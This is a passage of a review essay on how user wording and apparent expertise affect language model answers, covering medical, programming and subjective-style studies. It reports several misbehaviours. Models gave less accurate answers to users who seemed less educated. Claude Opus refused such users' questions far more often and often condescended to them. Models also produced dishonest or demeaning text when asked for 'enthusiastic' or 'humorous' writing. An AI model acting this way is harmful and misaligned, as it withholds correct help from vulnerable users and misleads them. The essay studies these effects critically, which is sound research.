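| Same question asked twice | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| Question asked positively and negatively | 71.9% | 71.5% |

The difference between plain and technical language was not statistically significant, and plain language did not make the models more susceptible to negative framing, contrary to what Yun and colleagues had expected. Chance had a larger effect than framing or style, since about a quarter of the answers changed direction when the question stayed the same.

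This null result is about consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose a model's answers to the plain questions always said that a treatment worked, and its answers to the technical ones always said that it didn't. Both styles would score 100%, because the agreement rates compare answers only within each style. To find out whether patients lose anything by using plain words, the researchers would also have to compare answers across the two styles or check them against the correct conclusion.

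The plain questions lost information. "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?", which doesn't specify the treatment or the type of womb cancer. The model could find both in the trial summaries, and Yun and colleagues suggest this may be why style made no difference. If so, the study is encouraging for products that already have the right documents, such as a hospital chatbot that can read the patient's record.

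Most systems have to find documents before answering, and everyday words may lead them to different documents than technical terms would. Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which a version of GPT-4 with access to search supported its answers to medical experts' questions better than its answers to the public's. Sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to the public. But the two groups probably asked about different things, so vocabulary may not explain the difference.

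In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered non-clinical features of patients' messages. Yun and colleagues report that changes to tone, sentence structure and demographic details shifted models' treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. This average doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. Demographic details such as age can also matter medically, so some of the changed recommendations may be right. The result is still a reason for caution about Yun and colleagues' finding, because it suggests that how a message is written can affect the advice even if plain vocabulary does not.

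### What the model infers about the user

A clean way to test whether signs of expertise matter is to keep the question the same and change the description of the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They placed a short biography before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, country of origin and whether English was the user's first language. The models answered 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, and also answered every question without a biography as a control.

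On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education than in the control. On the science questions, Claude Opus was again significantly less accurate for these users, while GPT-4's slight decline was not statistically significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who had little education and were not native speakers.

This is hard to defend as a way of adapting to the user, because the questions were multiple choice. A simpler explanation may suit someone with less schooling, but the correct option is the same for everyone. The models were often able to identify it, since they chose it for other users.

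Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% in the control. In some cases it told the user that the terminology seemed to be outside their experience. The researchers judged 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than anyone else.

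Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and the model may learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed.

Models seldom did better with a highly educated user's biography than with no biography. Claude Opus did better than with no biography for some users with the backgrounds of PhD students, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences by country among highly educated users. This is some evidence that appearing uneducated worsens the answers a user gets, and much weaker evidence that appearing expert improves them. Using a technical term might therefore help mainly by keeping the user from appearing uneducated.

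The experiment doesn't show that a technical term is a strong enough signal to have that effect. A biography states the user's background outright, while a word like "paraesthesia" only hints at it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their biographies, most of which a language model wrote, tend towards caricature. The model may have treated a rambling account of life in a small village as a cue to play a part.

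Yun and colleagues cite a later study, by Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), which found that implicit markers of identity can influence models' medical advice. Chatbots that retain earlier conversations may also hold a lot of information about users who reveal nothing about themselves in the current prompt. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may treat such users better.

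### Whether a model can tell which terms people know

To suit an answer to a layperson, a model needs to know roughly which words laypeople understand. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and UltraMedical, a version of it trained further on medical text. Each of 2,990 test items contained a term from a patient's health record and the surrounding text. The model had to say whether a layperson would be unlikely to understand the term.

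When judging who would know a term, Llama-3.1-8B was right 58.8% of the time and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. They did far better at choosing a term's correct definition from five options, scoring 76.1% and 74.1%, where guessing would give 20%. The low scores on the first task therefore don't seem to be due to misunderstanding the terms.

UltraMedical and Llama-3.1-8B made opposite mistakes. In 367 of the 368 cases where only UltraMedical was wrong, it had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. In 196 of the 197 cases where only Llama-3.1-8B was wrong, it had missed jargon, including everyday words with a special clinical meaning, such as "tears", which may refer to torn muscle in a medical record. Medical training appears to have made UltraMedical more likely to treat any word in a medical setting as specialised.

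The scores probably make both models look worse than they are. All the terms, including those labelled as ordinary, came from a list of terms that experts considered too difficult for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then used a program to relabel a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to an everyday one in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. When UltraMedical labelled "addiction" as jargon, its label matched the experts' original judgment.

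The study also covers only one family of small models, and larger models may be much better at estimating what people know. For models of this size, though, there is little reason to expect an instruction such as "avoid words I won't understand" to work.

### What usage records can show

Experiments like these use questions that researchers chose or wrote. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of education someone would need to understand the user's prompts and its own responses.

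The two estimates were closely correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states, where 1 would mean that the averages lay on a straight line. Appel and colleagues conclude that the way people prompt Claude affects how it responds, and that it tends to give sophisticated responses only to sophisticated prompts.

Claude may well adjust to the user's wording, but these correlations can't show it, because people in different places also ask for different things. The report's own figures for two kinds of request illustrate the problem:

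| Estimated years of education needed | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Managing everyday life | 9.1 | 9.4 |

Suppose that people made only these two kinds of request, and that wording had no effect on Claude's replies. If software made up 20% of conversations in one country, its averages would be 10.0 years for prompts and 10.3 for responses. If software made up 60% in another, its averages would be 11.9 and 12.0. In general, when software makes up a share $s$ of a country's conversations, the averages are

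$$\text{prompts} = 9.1 + 4.7s, \qquad \text{responses} = 9.4 + 4.4s$$

Both rise linearly with $s$, so the correlation across countries would be exactly 1. The choice of task alone can produce a stronger correlation than Appel and colleagues found.

The data are also averaged by country, so even a perfect correlation between countries wouldn't show that one person would get a more sophisticated answer by rewording a request. And because Claude rated both sides of each conversation, anything that led it to overestimate the difficulty of a prompt, such as a few technical terms, may have led it to overestimate the reply's difficulty too.

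A difficult answer isn't necessarily better. Someone who asks in plain words how to remove a wine stain should get a plain reply. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 78% of conversations about everyday life and 61% of those about software. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, perhaps because people there attempted harder tasks. US states with more sophisticated prompts had higher success rates, but the relationship was no longer significant after Appel and colleagues controlled for other features of the conversations.

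Researchers could try to isolate the effect of wording in these records by comparing users who asked for the same thing in different words. This might not be enough, because two requests to "fix my code" can differ greatly in difficulty. Giving Claude the same request in both technical and everyday language would test the effect more directly.

A later report in the series (Anthropic, 2026) found that more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users have developed better habits and strategies. Task choice explains their success less easily than it explains the correlations between countries, because Claude tends to do worse on more complex work. But people who got poor answers early on may have stopped using Claude. If so, a larger share of experienced users would be people who had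 done well from the start.

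## Whether beginning programmers lack the words or leave out information

Researchers who study prompts for code can check the result by running the generated program on test cases. A group based mainly at Northeastern University, Wellesley College and Oberlin College has used this method to study why beginners' prompts fail. They asked students what had gone wrong, looked for words that successful prompts had in common, and then changed the words to see whether the results changed. Most of the students had taken one university programming course, so "non-expert" here means a beginner in the subject of the request.

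### What students blamed

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning coders at three institutions. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that these students saw the wording of their prompts as a key obstacle. Feldman and Anderson (2024) heard the same from students with no coding experience. Teachers and other researchers have also blamed technical language. Lucchetti and colleagues cite, for example, *NoviCode*, a 2024 paper by Mordechai, Goldberg and Tsarfaty about generating programs from novices' requests.

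The students' explanation is only a guess, because they couldn't see what the model would have done with a different prompt. They also knew enough Python to solve the tasks themselves. Someone who understands a task and believes the prompt describes all of it may see no explanation for a failure except the wording.

In *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) published 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote in this experiment for 48 small programming tasks. Each student attempted eight tasks in a session of about 75 minutes. For each task, the student saw the name of a function (a named piece of a program), its inputs and a few examples of correct output, then described in English what the function should do. The model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, received the name, the inputs and the student's description, but not the examples. The student then saw which examples the generated code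 got wrong, and could edit the description or move on.

Students saw examples instead of a written task, so they had no text to copy. Ordinary coursework often includes a written task, and *From Prompts to Propositions* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which some students pasted in the whole task description.

One task was to turn numbers into letters, with 0 for A, 1 for B and so on, and −1 marking a break. One student told the model to build a single string (the programmer's word for a piece of text) of capital letters, put a space wherever −1 occurred, and split the string at the spaces. That description produced working code 80% of the time. Another student wrote that at each −1 the function should "create a new string and add it to the list", which never worked. Both students knew the words "string" and "list", but the second never asked for capital letters and left it unclear what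 the new string should contain.

Students succeeded on their first attempt in 187 of 637 cases (29%) and after further attempts in another 185, for a total of 58%. An expert had written a working description of each task, so the tasks were within the model's abilities.

Bad luck explains few of the failures. Babe and colleagues ran the students' prompts 200 times each on five other models. Only one prompt that had failed for the student succeeded more than 80% of the time with GPT-3.5, and only two did with StarCoderBase, an open model for code. On average, StarCoderBase succeeded in 65% of its attempts with prompts that had worked on the first try, and in 8% with prompts that had failed on the first try. So most of the failing prompts had a flaw that caused more than one model to fail.

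They used a regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the pass rate differed between prompts with and without a given word, while allowing for some tasks being harder than others. Certain technical terms were associated with higher pass rates. The association for "return" is easy to explain, because the tests could check only returned answers and the model tended to print answers unless instructed otherwise. A function that returns its answer passes it back to the program that called it, while a function that prints its answer only displays it on the screen.

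Such a correlation can't show that the words themselves helped, because students who write "return" or "concatenate" may also be better programmers who remember to mention more of what the function must do.

### Changing one term at a time

Lucchetti and colleagues directly tested the effect of students' word choice. They took 953 of the first and last prompts that students had written for each task, and two teachers of introductory programming marked every term for 12 common concepts, such as strings, lists and loops. The researchers then replaced all the terms for one concept and left the rest of the prompt alone. For example, they changed "integers" to "whole numbers" in "Convert the input into integers and check if it is a prime number". They used 65 such replacements, all based on terms that students used. Some made a prompt more technical and others less.

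They generated 200 programs from each prompt before and after each change, using three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. Most replacements made little difference. For instance, it didn't matter whether a function would "take", "get" or "accept" its input.

These are some of the changes in pass rate, in percentage points, among prompts that originally contained the first term:

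| Original term and its replacement | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return" to "print" | −19 | −21 | −48 |
| "print" to "return" | +7 | +6 | +23 |
| "print" to "produce" | +5 | +10 | +25 |
| "string" to "set of characters" | −8 | −8 | −15 |
| "string" to "word" | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| "word" to "string" | +5 | +2 | +7 |

The largest losses came from words that mean something else to a programmer. "Print" describes a different behaviour from the one intended, so a model that prints the answer is following the prompt. Using "set" in place of "list" lowered GPT-4o mini's pass rate by 19 points for a similar reason. In Python, a set is a separate kind of collection that drops duplicates and keeps no fixed order. "Word" is vaguer than "string" but has no other meaning in Python, and it did almost no harm.

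The third row of the table fits poorly with the idea that students need technical terms. Replacing "print" with the everyday word "produce" repaired prompts about as well as replacing it with "return" did. Removing the misleading word mattered, and its substitute didn't have to be the technical term.

Lucchetti and colleagues slightly overstate their result for GPT-4o mini when they conclude that correcting students' terms produced no statistically reliable gain for any concept. Their main table lists only four reliable changes for this model, all losses, but the appendix lists 22, including 7 gains. The gains include those for the standard terms "list", "return" and "typecast" (converting data from one type to another).

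Some of these gains may be due to chance. Testing 65 replacements on three models made 195 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about ten would be significant even if no replacement had any effect. Around five of those would be gains, and the appendix has nine significant gains across the three models. The correct term "concatenate", which means joining strings end to end, significantly lowered GPT-4o mini's pass rate, which would be strange if these prompts failed for lack of technical vocabulary. The gain from "return" is more believable because it is large and has an obvious explanation.

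The design also made gains harder to detect than losses. Replacing every term for a list with "set" introduces an error into nearly all the prompts that mention a list. Replacing every term with "list" changes nothing in the many prompts that already say "list", so averaging dilutes any benefit to the others. The researchers changed only one concept at a time, although the typical prompt contained three technical terms. A direct test would take only the failing prompts with a nonstandard term and correct all such terms at once.

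Replacing single words also can't show what happens when a user has no name for the goal. These students had taken a course that taught them "list" and "loop", and the function's name often supplied the other terms they needed. A student whose screen shows a function called "check_prime" doesn't have to remember the term "prime number". With only the names and no description, the model passed the tests about 5% of the time. But the names may have spared students the kind of search that the PowerPoint users went through before they learned the term "motion path". The result is good evidence that near-synonyms for basic programming concepts matter little, but much weaker evidence about someone who wants a motion path and can only write "zigzag".

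### Counting clues in a sales-tax prompt

To study missing information, Lucchetti and colleagues divided the requirements of each task into clues. One task gives the function a grocery list and a tax rate, and asks for the total bill. In the first example, the shopper buys six cartons of eggs at \$0.99, one milk at \$1.49 and two loaves at \$3.50, with 7% tax. The goods cost \$14.43, and

$$14.43 \times 1.07 = 15.4401$$

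but the example gives the answer as 15.44. The function therefore has to round to two decimal places.

One student's first description explained that the inputs were a list of lists and a tax rate. The student told the model to multiply the second and third items in each list, add up the results and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. The arithmetic was right, but the code failed because it didn't round. The student then added, without using the word "round", that a number with more than two decimal places should be shortened to two, and the new code passed. This fits the explanation that students leave out information, because adding a fact in plain words fixed the prompt.

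Another student, whom the researchers call S23, wrote four prompts and gave up. The task has eight clues, and their annotations show what changed:

| Clue | S23's first prompt | S23's last prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The first input is a list | Yes | Yes |
| How the list is organised | Yes | Yes |
| The second input is the sales tax | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply each price by the quantity | No | Yes |
| Add up the results | Yes | No |
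| Apply the sales tax | Yes | Yes |
| Round to two decimal places | No | No |
| Return the total | Yes | Yes |

S23's second prompt made a trivial change to the wording, and the third gave more detail about how the list was organised, which was already clear. Only the fourth mentioned the multiplication. It also dropped the instruction to add up the results, but the model didn't need that instruction. Many other students reached the same point and succeeded once they mentioned rounding, so rounding was the only fact missing from S23's prompt.

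Across 33 tasks, the researchers annotated 290 sequences of prompts, each from one student working on one task. When the last prompt in a sequence contained every clue, it succeeded 90% of the time. When at least one clue was missing, it succeeded 29% of the time. (Lucchetti and colleagues had reported 86% and 40% in their 2024 preprint, which covered 303 sequences.) They later ran the same final prompts on newer models:

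| Model | Pass rate with every clue | Pass rate with a clue missing | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, which the students used | 90% | 29% | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% | 40 |

The first row probably overstates how well a complete prompt works. Students stopped when their code passed, so a complete prompt that failed by bad luck was usually not their last. The other rows partly avoid this problem, because the newer models' results didn't affect when students stopped.

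Nearly a third of the prompts with missing clues succeeded in the original experiment, and GPT-4o's pass rate with them was close to half, so the claim in the paper's introduction that such prompts almost always fail is an exaggeration. Most of the original successes had a simple explanation. Some prompts listed the answers to the examples, so the code passed without solving the general problem. In others, the function's name supplied the missing clue, or the omission did not matter. For instance, Python joins strings and lists with the same symbol, so code can work even if the student confuses the two.

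### Students who kept getting the same wrong result

S23's third prompt brought back a wrong result from earlier in the session. Lucchetti and colleagues call this a cycle. Students who entered a cycle eventually solved the task 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students who didn't. For cycles of more than three steps, the rate was 14%.

These percentages partly reflect how the researchers define a cycle. A student who succeeds on the first try can't have one, because it takes at least two failures to get the same wrong result twice. Hard tasks and weak prompts also produce more cycles and more failures. The 42-point difference is therefore a poor estimate of how much harm a cycle does.

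Although clues were missing in 90% of the cycles, 66% of the students' edits within them only rephrased, expanded or trimmed what the prompt already contained, or made changes of no substance. The PowerPoint users also tended to make such edits. Of the 44 student sequences that broke out of a cycle, 20 did so by adding detail to an existing clue, 13 by adding a new clue and 7 through a trivial edit.

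How much these figures matter depends on what counts as adding detail, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The method section defines one kind of edit as rewording a clue without removing detail, but the results section describes the same kind as adding detail. Some of the 20 escapes may therefore have been successful rewordings.

This also affects another of their results. Of the steps that led to success, 28% were edits of this kind, 11% were trivial rewrites and 4% removed detail. Lucchetti and colleagues add these up and say that rephrasing without a new clue leads to success less than half the time. But the 43% total is the share of successes that came from rephrasing, so it doesn't show how often rephrasing succeeded. If 43 of 100 successes came from rephrasing, its success rate would be 14% if students had rephrased 300 times and 86% if they had rephrased 50 times. A better figure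 for their argument is that when a prompt had fewer than half of the clues, adding or removing detail led to success only 10% of the time.

### Complete prompts that failed

A few prompts failed even though they contained every clue. In one task, the function receives a dictionary, a Python table that pairs names with values, and has to add up the masses of the planets. The table also contains the Sun and Pluto, which the function should skip. One student wrote that if the key (the name in an entry) is a planet, the function should add its mass to the total. But the table was called "planets", and the model wrote code that checked whether each name was in "planets". Every name was, so the code also added the masses of the Sun and Pluto.

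That prompt wasn't missing any technical terms. A human programmer probably wouldn't read "is a planet" as "is in the table called planets", so this is a fairly clear case of brittle grounding.

Another student's prompt for the same task mentioned that the names began with a capital letter, and the model used this to decide whether something was a planet. When the student deleted the remark, the model listed the eight planets by name and the code worked. The model could already tell planets from other bodies. A true but irrelevant fact had caused the error, so adding accurate information to a prompt doesn't always help.

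In a third task, the function had to capitalise every other letter of a string. For three students, the model produced code that capitalised the right letters but moved them to the front, so "banana" would become "BNNaaa" instead of "BaNaNa".

The model also had trouble with sorting. One task was to pick out the physicists from a list of scientists and return their names in order of graduation year. One student asked for "just the names in order of what year they graduated". The model dropped the years and then sorted the names alphabetically. The student's next prompt succeeded, though it differed only in its line breaks and a comma after "names". The comma may have helped by slightly separating the two steps. But the model's output also varied by chance, so the first prompt might have worked on a second try. A student could easily conclude from this that prompts succeed or fail because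 of punctuation.

Lucchetti and colleagues suggest that the sorting error occurs because programmers rarely delete the information they need for a sort before sorting, so the model was trained on few examples of sorting after such a deletion. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They attribute the failures of complete prompts in general to ambiguous language and the model's limits, not to students' vocabulary.

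Beginners might be able to diagnose such failures by reading the generated code, where a line that checks for names in "planets" is a visible mistake. But *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) indicates that beginners also struggle to understand code that a model has written.

### Whether the missing clues caused the failures

*Substance Beats Style* uses a stronger method to study wording than to study missing information. The researchers changed the terms in students' prompts and measured the result, but they didn't add missing clues to failing prompts. They only observed that prompts with all their clues did better, which is a correlation, like the earlier one between technical terms and success. More able students may have included more clues and also written more clearly.

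The tasks also differed in how many clues they had. A task about finding the multiples of a number had two, while the sales-tax task had eight. It is easier to include every clue when there are only two, and such a task may also be easier for the model. This could explain some of the difference between 90% and 29%.

The sequences of edits provide better evidence. In the sales-tax task, the same student wrote both prompts, and the second repeated the first with one fact added. Neither the student's ability nor the difficulty of the task can explain why the second prompt succeeded. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because many students succeeded after adding the same fact.

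A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the clues. Experienced teachers drew up each list from what successful prompts tended to contain and from the experts' descriptions. Such a list will be associated with success to some extent, even if some items are unnecessary. For example, S23's deleted instruction to add up the results was on the list, although the model could succeed without it.

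The lists also can't record whether a clue is correct. In a task about the best exam scores, the function had to return up to five names. The paper cites one student's prompt as containing all the clues and attributes its failure to the model's sorting. But that prompt asked for four names, so the code would have been wrong even if the model had sorted correctly. In the number-to-letter task, the list includes turning numbers into letters but not that the letters must be capitals, which the tests required.

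Terms and clues are also sometimes hard to tell apart. The list of clues for one task includes "return not print", so the same mistake counts as poor vocabulary in one half of the study and as missing information in the other. Counting it both ways is defensible, because a student who writes "print" has used the wrong term and has also given the model a wrong instruction.

The experiment's setting limits how far the result applies to other users. The students had examples that fixed the objective exactly, and each failed test showed them that something was wrong and often what it was. Someone asking a chatbot for a budget spreadsheet usually has neither. But unlike ordinary users, the students didn't start with a goal of their own. They had to work out the objective from the examples before they could describe it, and they may have left out some details because they never noticed them.

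Automatic tests also reject some answers that most people would accept. A shopper who got 15.4401 from a chatbot would read it as \$15.44 and be satisfied. Some of the missing clues would therefore not matter in everyday use.

### Taking detail out of complete prompts

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, ran an experiment closer to the missing one. They removed information from very detailed prompts and measured the effect on the same task. The tasks came from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, and ParEval, a set of scientific programming problems. From ParEval, they used 60 problems that require serial code, which runs one step at a time, and 60 that require OpenMP, a system for running parts of a program at the same time.

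GPT-4.1 drafted the detailed prompts, and the researchers produced shorter ones by summarising them or by deleting paragraphs or blocks of sentences. Each problem had 41 versions, from the function's name and inputs alone to the full description. These are the pass rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the largest of the four Qwen models they tested:

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, serial | ParEval, OpenMP |
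|---|---|---|---|
| Original from the benchmark | 86.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Most detailed version | 86.0% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Most detailed version with about a fifth of its paragraphs deleted | 74.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Deleting paragraphs at random lowered the pass rate on all three sets, by as much as 20 points. The remaining paragraphs were unchanged, so differences in students' vocabulary can't explain the drop.

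The amount of text mattered less than its content. On HumanEval, a summary of at most 100 words did as well as the full description, but deleting a fifth of the description's paragraphs made the results clearly worse. A summary can keep every important fact, while deletion may remove one. Babe and colleagues had similarly found that students' first prompts averaged 28.8 words whether they succeeded or failed. Students told to "add more detail" could do so, as S23 did, and still leave out the fact the model needs.

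Extra detail raised Qwen's pass rate on the OpenMP problems from 66.7% to 96.7%, but users might not get the same gain by stating their objectives more fully, because GPT-4.1 was given the correct solution when it drafted the prompts. Zi and colleagues kept the solution from appearing word for word in the prompts, but they list step-by-step instructions among the most useful kinds of detail, along with exact descriptions of inputs and outputs and the handling of unusual cases. Users can be expected to know what should happen in an unusual case, but the steps of a parallel algorithm are part of the solution, and a user who knew them would need the model less.

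The method itself also produced part of the gain, because the researchers required every detailed prompt to work at least 80% of the time with this same Qwen model and edited or regenerated 25 ParEval prompts that fell short. This objection applies less to the effect of deleting paragraphs in the other models, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, for which the researchers report similar trends. None of the prompts came from novices, so the study shows that missing detail causes failures but not how often it causes novices' failures.

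### What a human programmer would fill in

Whether a prompt leaves out information depends partly on who reads it. A programmer asked to total a grocery bill would probably round it to the nearest cent without being told, because prices are in whole cents. For a competent human reader, then, the first student's sales-tax prompt was nearly complete, and the model failed to supply something most people take for granted. But S23's first prompt had the function add up the prices without multiplying them by the quantities, and a human who followed it faithfully would have got the bill wrong.

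The clue counts don't distinguish between these two omissions. Lucchetti and colleagues compared models with one another, not with human programmers working from the same descriptions. If people could write correct code from most of the failing prompts, the students would have left out little that another person needed, and much of the failure would be due to the model's inability to infer what a person could. If people also got stuck, or had to ask about the same facts, the students' omissions would be the better explanation.

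GPT-4o's 46% pass rate on incomplete prompts suggests that models can supply some of these facts themselves. A wrong word may be harder to make up for than a missing fact. When "print" replaced "return", the performance of the smaller GPT-4o mini fell more than that of either Llama model.

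## What ordinary words make a model do

"Witty" and "thorough" have no fixed meaning in a request for an article, unlike "print" in a programming prompt. To find out whether a model handles such a word as people expect, researchers have to measure how adding the word changes the output, which is called its operational semantics, and compare that with the change people had in mind.

A word's effect on a model can be very different from its ordinary meaning. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an informal experiment with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The researchers trained an invented word until asking for that kind of answer produced a single sentence. They then asked the model for synonyms, and one it gave was "lack". *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts that adding "Give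 me a lack answer" to a question made the replies substantially shorter, though English speakers wouldn't normally think to ask for a short answer that way.

### Turning an adjective into a direction

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, built the thesaurus error detector (TED) to search for words whose effects differ from what people expect. TED first represents each word's effect on a model's output as a list of numbers.

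Take the prompts "write an article about cats" and "write an enthusiastic article about cats". The model writes an article in response to the prompt with the adjective. The researchers then go back to the plain prompt and calculate what change inside the model would make it more likely to produce that enthusiastic article. A model represents each piece of a prompt as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows, for each of those numbers, how fast the log-probability of the article rises as the number increases. Averaging over $n$ prompts gives the word's vector:

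$$e_{\text{op}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{e(x_i)} \log p(o_{i,w} \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a plain prompt, $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of one piece of it, and $o_{i,w}$ is the text the model wrote when the prompt also contained the word $w$. The vector is the average direction to push the plain prompt to make it act like the prompt with $w$ in it. Jones and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts in which the model edited its own answers to ethical questions.

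They compared the vectors of two words by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{e_{\text{op}}(w_1) \cdot e_{\text{op}}(w_2)}{\lVert e_{\text{op}}(w_1)\rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{op}}(w_2)\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers counted two words as having similar effects if the result was 0.98 or above, and dissimilar effects if it was below −0.5. These comparisons form a thesaurus of the words' effects on that model.

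Ten paid annotators then answered questions about what they would expect from an edit. For example, if they told someone to make a text more professional and it became more disrespectful, would that be expected, unexpected or neither? Three annotators judged each pair of words, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. Because labelling is expensive, they judged only the 1,260 of 27,084 possible pairs whose vectors were very similar or very dissimilar. GPT-4 produced a second, cheaper set of judgments.

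TED looks for two kinds of mismatch. An unexpected side effect occurs when two words have similar effects in the model but people don't expect one to bring the other, as when a request for "light-hearted" text produces insults. An inadequate update occurs when people expect one quality to bring another but the model's vectors for the two point in different directions. Jones and colleagues give the example of a "thorough" text that is no more detailed.

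Similar vectors don't prove that a failure will occur, so the researchers finally tested the mismatches on real outputs. The model wrote one text with the word in the prompt and one without, and GPT-4 judged which was, for example, more dishonest. The researchers repeated this on 100 prompts for each of 30 randomly chosen mismatches. They tested editing, in which the model revised its own answers, and steering, which is closer to what an ordinary user does and in which the model wrote something new, such as a "witty" essay.

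### What the detector found

When asked for an "enthusiastic" piece of writing, Llama 3 8B produced text that GPT-4 judged more dishonest than the plain version in 97% of tests. Edits to make text "humorous" made it more demeaning in 100% of tests according to the paper's main text, or in 99 of 100 according to its appendix. Asking for "witty" writing produced more disrespectful text 98% of the time from both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the other model tested.

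The researchers tested whether the vectors were useful by comparing TED with a baseline that didn't use them and chose pairs only because people or GPT-4 called them unexpected. The table shows the share of side-effect pairs for which the predicted change appeared in at least 90% of tests.

| Task, and who supplied the expectations | Llama 3 8B, TED | Llama 3 8B, baseline | Mistral 7B, TED | Mistral 7B, baseline |
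|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, GPT-4 | 23.3% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 12.1% |
| Editing, people | 56.7% | 6.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Steering, GPT-4 | 40.0% | 6.7% | 51.6% | 9.1% |
| Steering, people | 56.7% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |

The paper's introduction gives 23% against 0% as the result for steering Llama 3, but its results show that those figures are for editing and that the figures for steering are stronger.

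TED was much worse at finding inadequate updates. In the steering tests, at most 3% of the candidates reached the 90% mark. One candidate was a request for a "thorough" text, because GPT-4 predicted that thorough writing would be more coherent. Llama 3's thorough texts were more coherent than its plain ones in 64 tests and less coherent in 36. Such effects may be weak because some models are already thorough, so requesting thoroughness changes little. OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* describes GPT-5 as trying to be thorough by default when it gathers context, and advises users to specify when it should be more or less thorough.

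### How surprising the side effects are

The 23% for Llama 3 is seven pairs out of 30, and three of the seven are hardly failures. "Playful" edits made text more whimsical, and "provocative" edits made it edgier and more offensive. GPT-4 supplied the expectations for this list, and here they don't seem to match what people would expect. The other four pairs are more worrying, because "humorous" edits made text more demeaning, harmful and cynical, and "quirky" edits made it more offensive. The steering list has the same weakness, since it counts terseness in "brief" writing as a failure.

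The human expectations have a different problem, because Jones and colleagues told the annotators to count a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, such as more insulting or hateful. An annotator who knew that jokes often offend people would still have had to call an offensive joke unexpected. The instruction may also have raised agreement among the annotators, who were unanimous on most pairs and split three ways on fewer than 4%.

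GPT-4's verdicts show the direction of a change but not its size, so texts that are only very slightly more demeaning in every comparison score 100%. The question asked for "A or B" and didn't offer a tie, although GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose. Some of its choices are hard to defend. It judged a comic essay about the return of "Grandpa's Farming Techniques" more hateful than the plain version, and an article about household gadgets more harmful when its title included "Your Toaster is Watching You".

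The researchers checked GPT-4 against people on 200 examples from two pairs of words. GPT-4 matched the majority of three annotators 84% of the time, while individual annotators matched that majority 91% of the time. So GPT-4 was a fairly good substitute for a person, but people often disagree about which of two texts is more unpleasant. All three annotators agreed on only 75% of the examples.

The prompts were also more extreme than those most users write. A request for a persuasive letter, for example, was followed by an instruction to make it "maximally persuasive". A colleague given that instruction might well exaggerate too.

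In the paper's main example of dishonesty, Llama 3's enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope presents the discovery of water vapour on Mars as a major breakthrough, though astronomers have known about it since the 1960s. Human publicists also oversell discoveries, and a model trained on their writing may have learned that enthusiasm and exaggeration go together. If so, the model may not have misunderstood the request for enthusiasm, although a user who asks for it still doesn't want false claims. Giving the same prompts to human writers would show how much of the effect comes from the model and how much from the style it was asked to imitate.

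TED searches for failures, so its percentages describe the pairs it selected, not how often "witty" goes wrong in ordinary use. Many of the selected pairs also didn't produce the expected failure. Llama 3's "empathetic" edits, for example, were more disrespectful in only 6 tests and less so in 84. The method still shows that a word can have a consistent effect the user never asked for. Jones and colleagues suggest replacing "enthusiastic" with "energetic" to avoid dishonesty. If that works, it would be good evidence of brittle grounding, because most people would use the two words almost interchangeably.

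### Side effects in larger models

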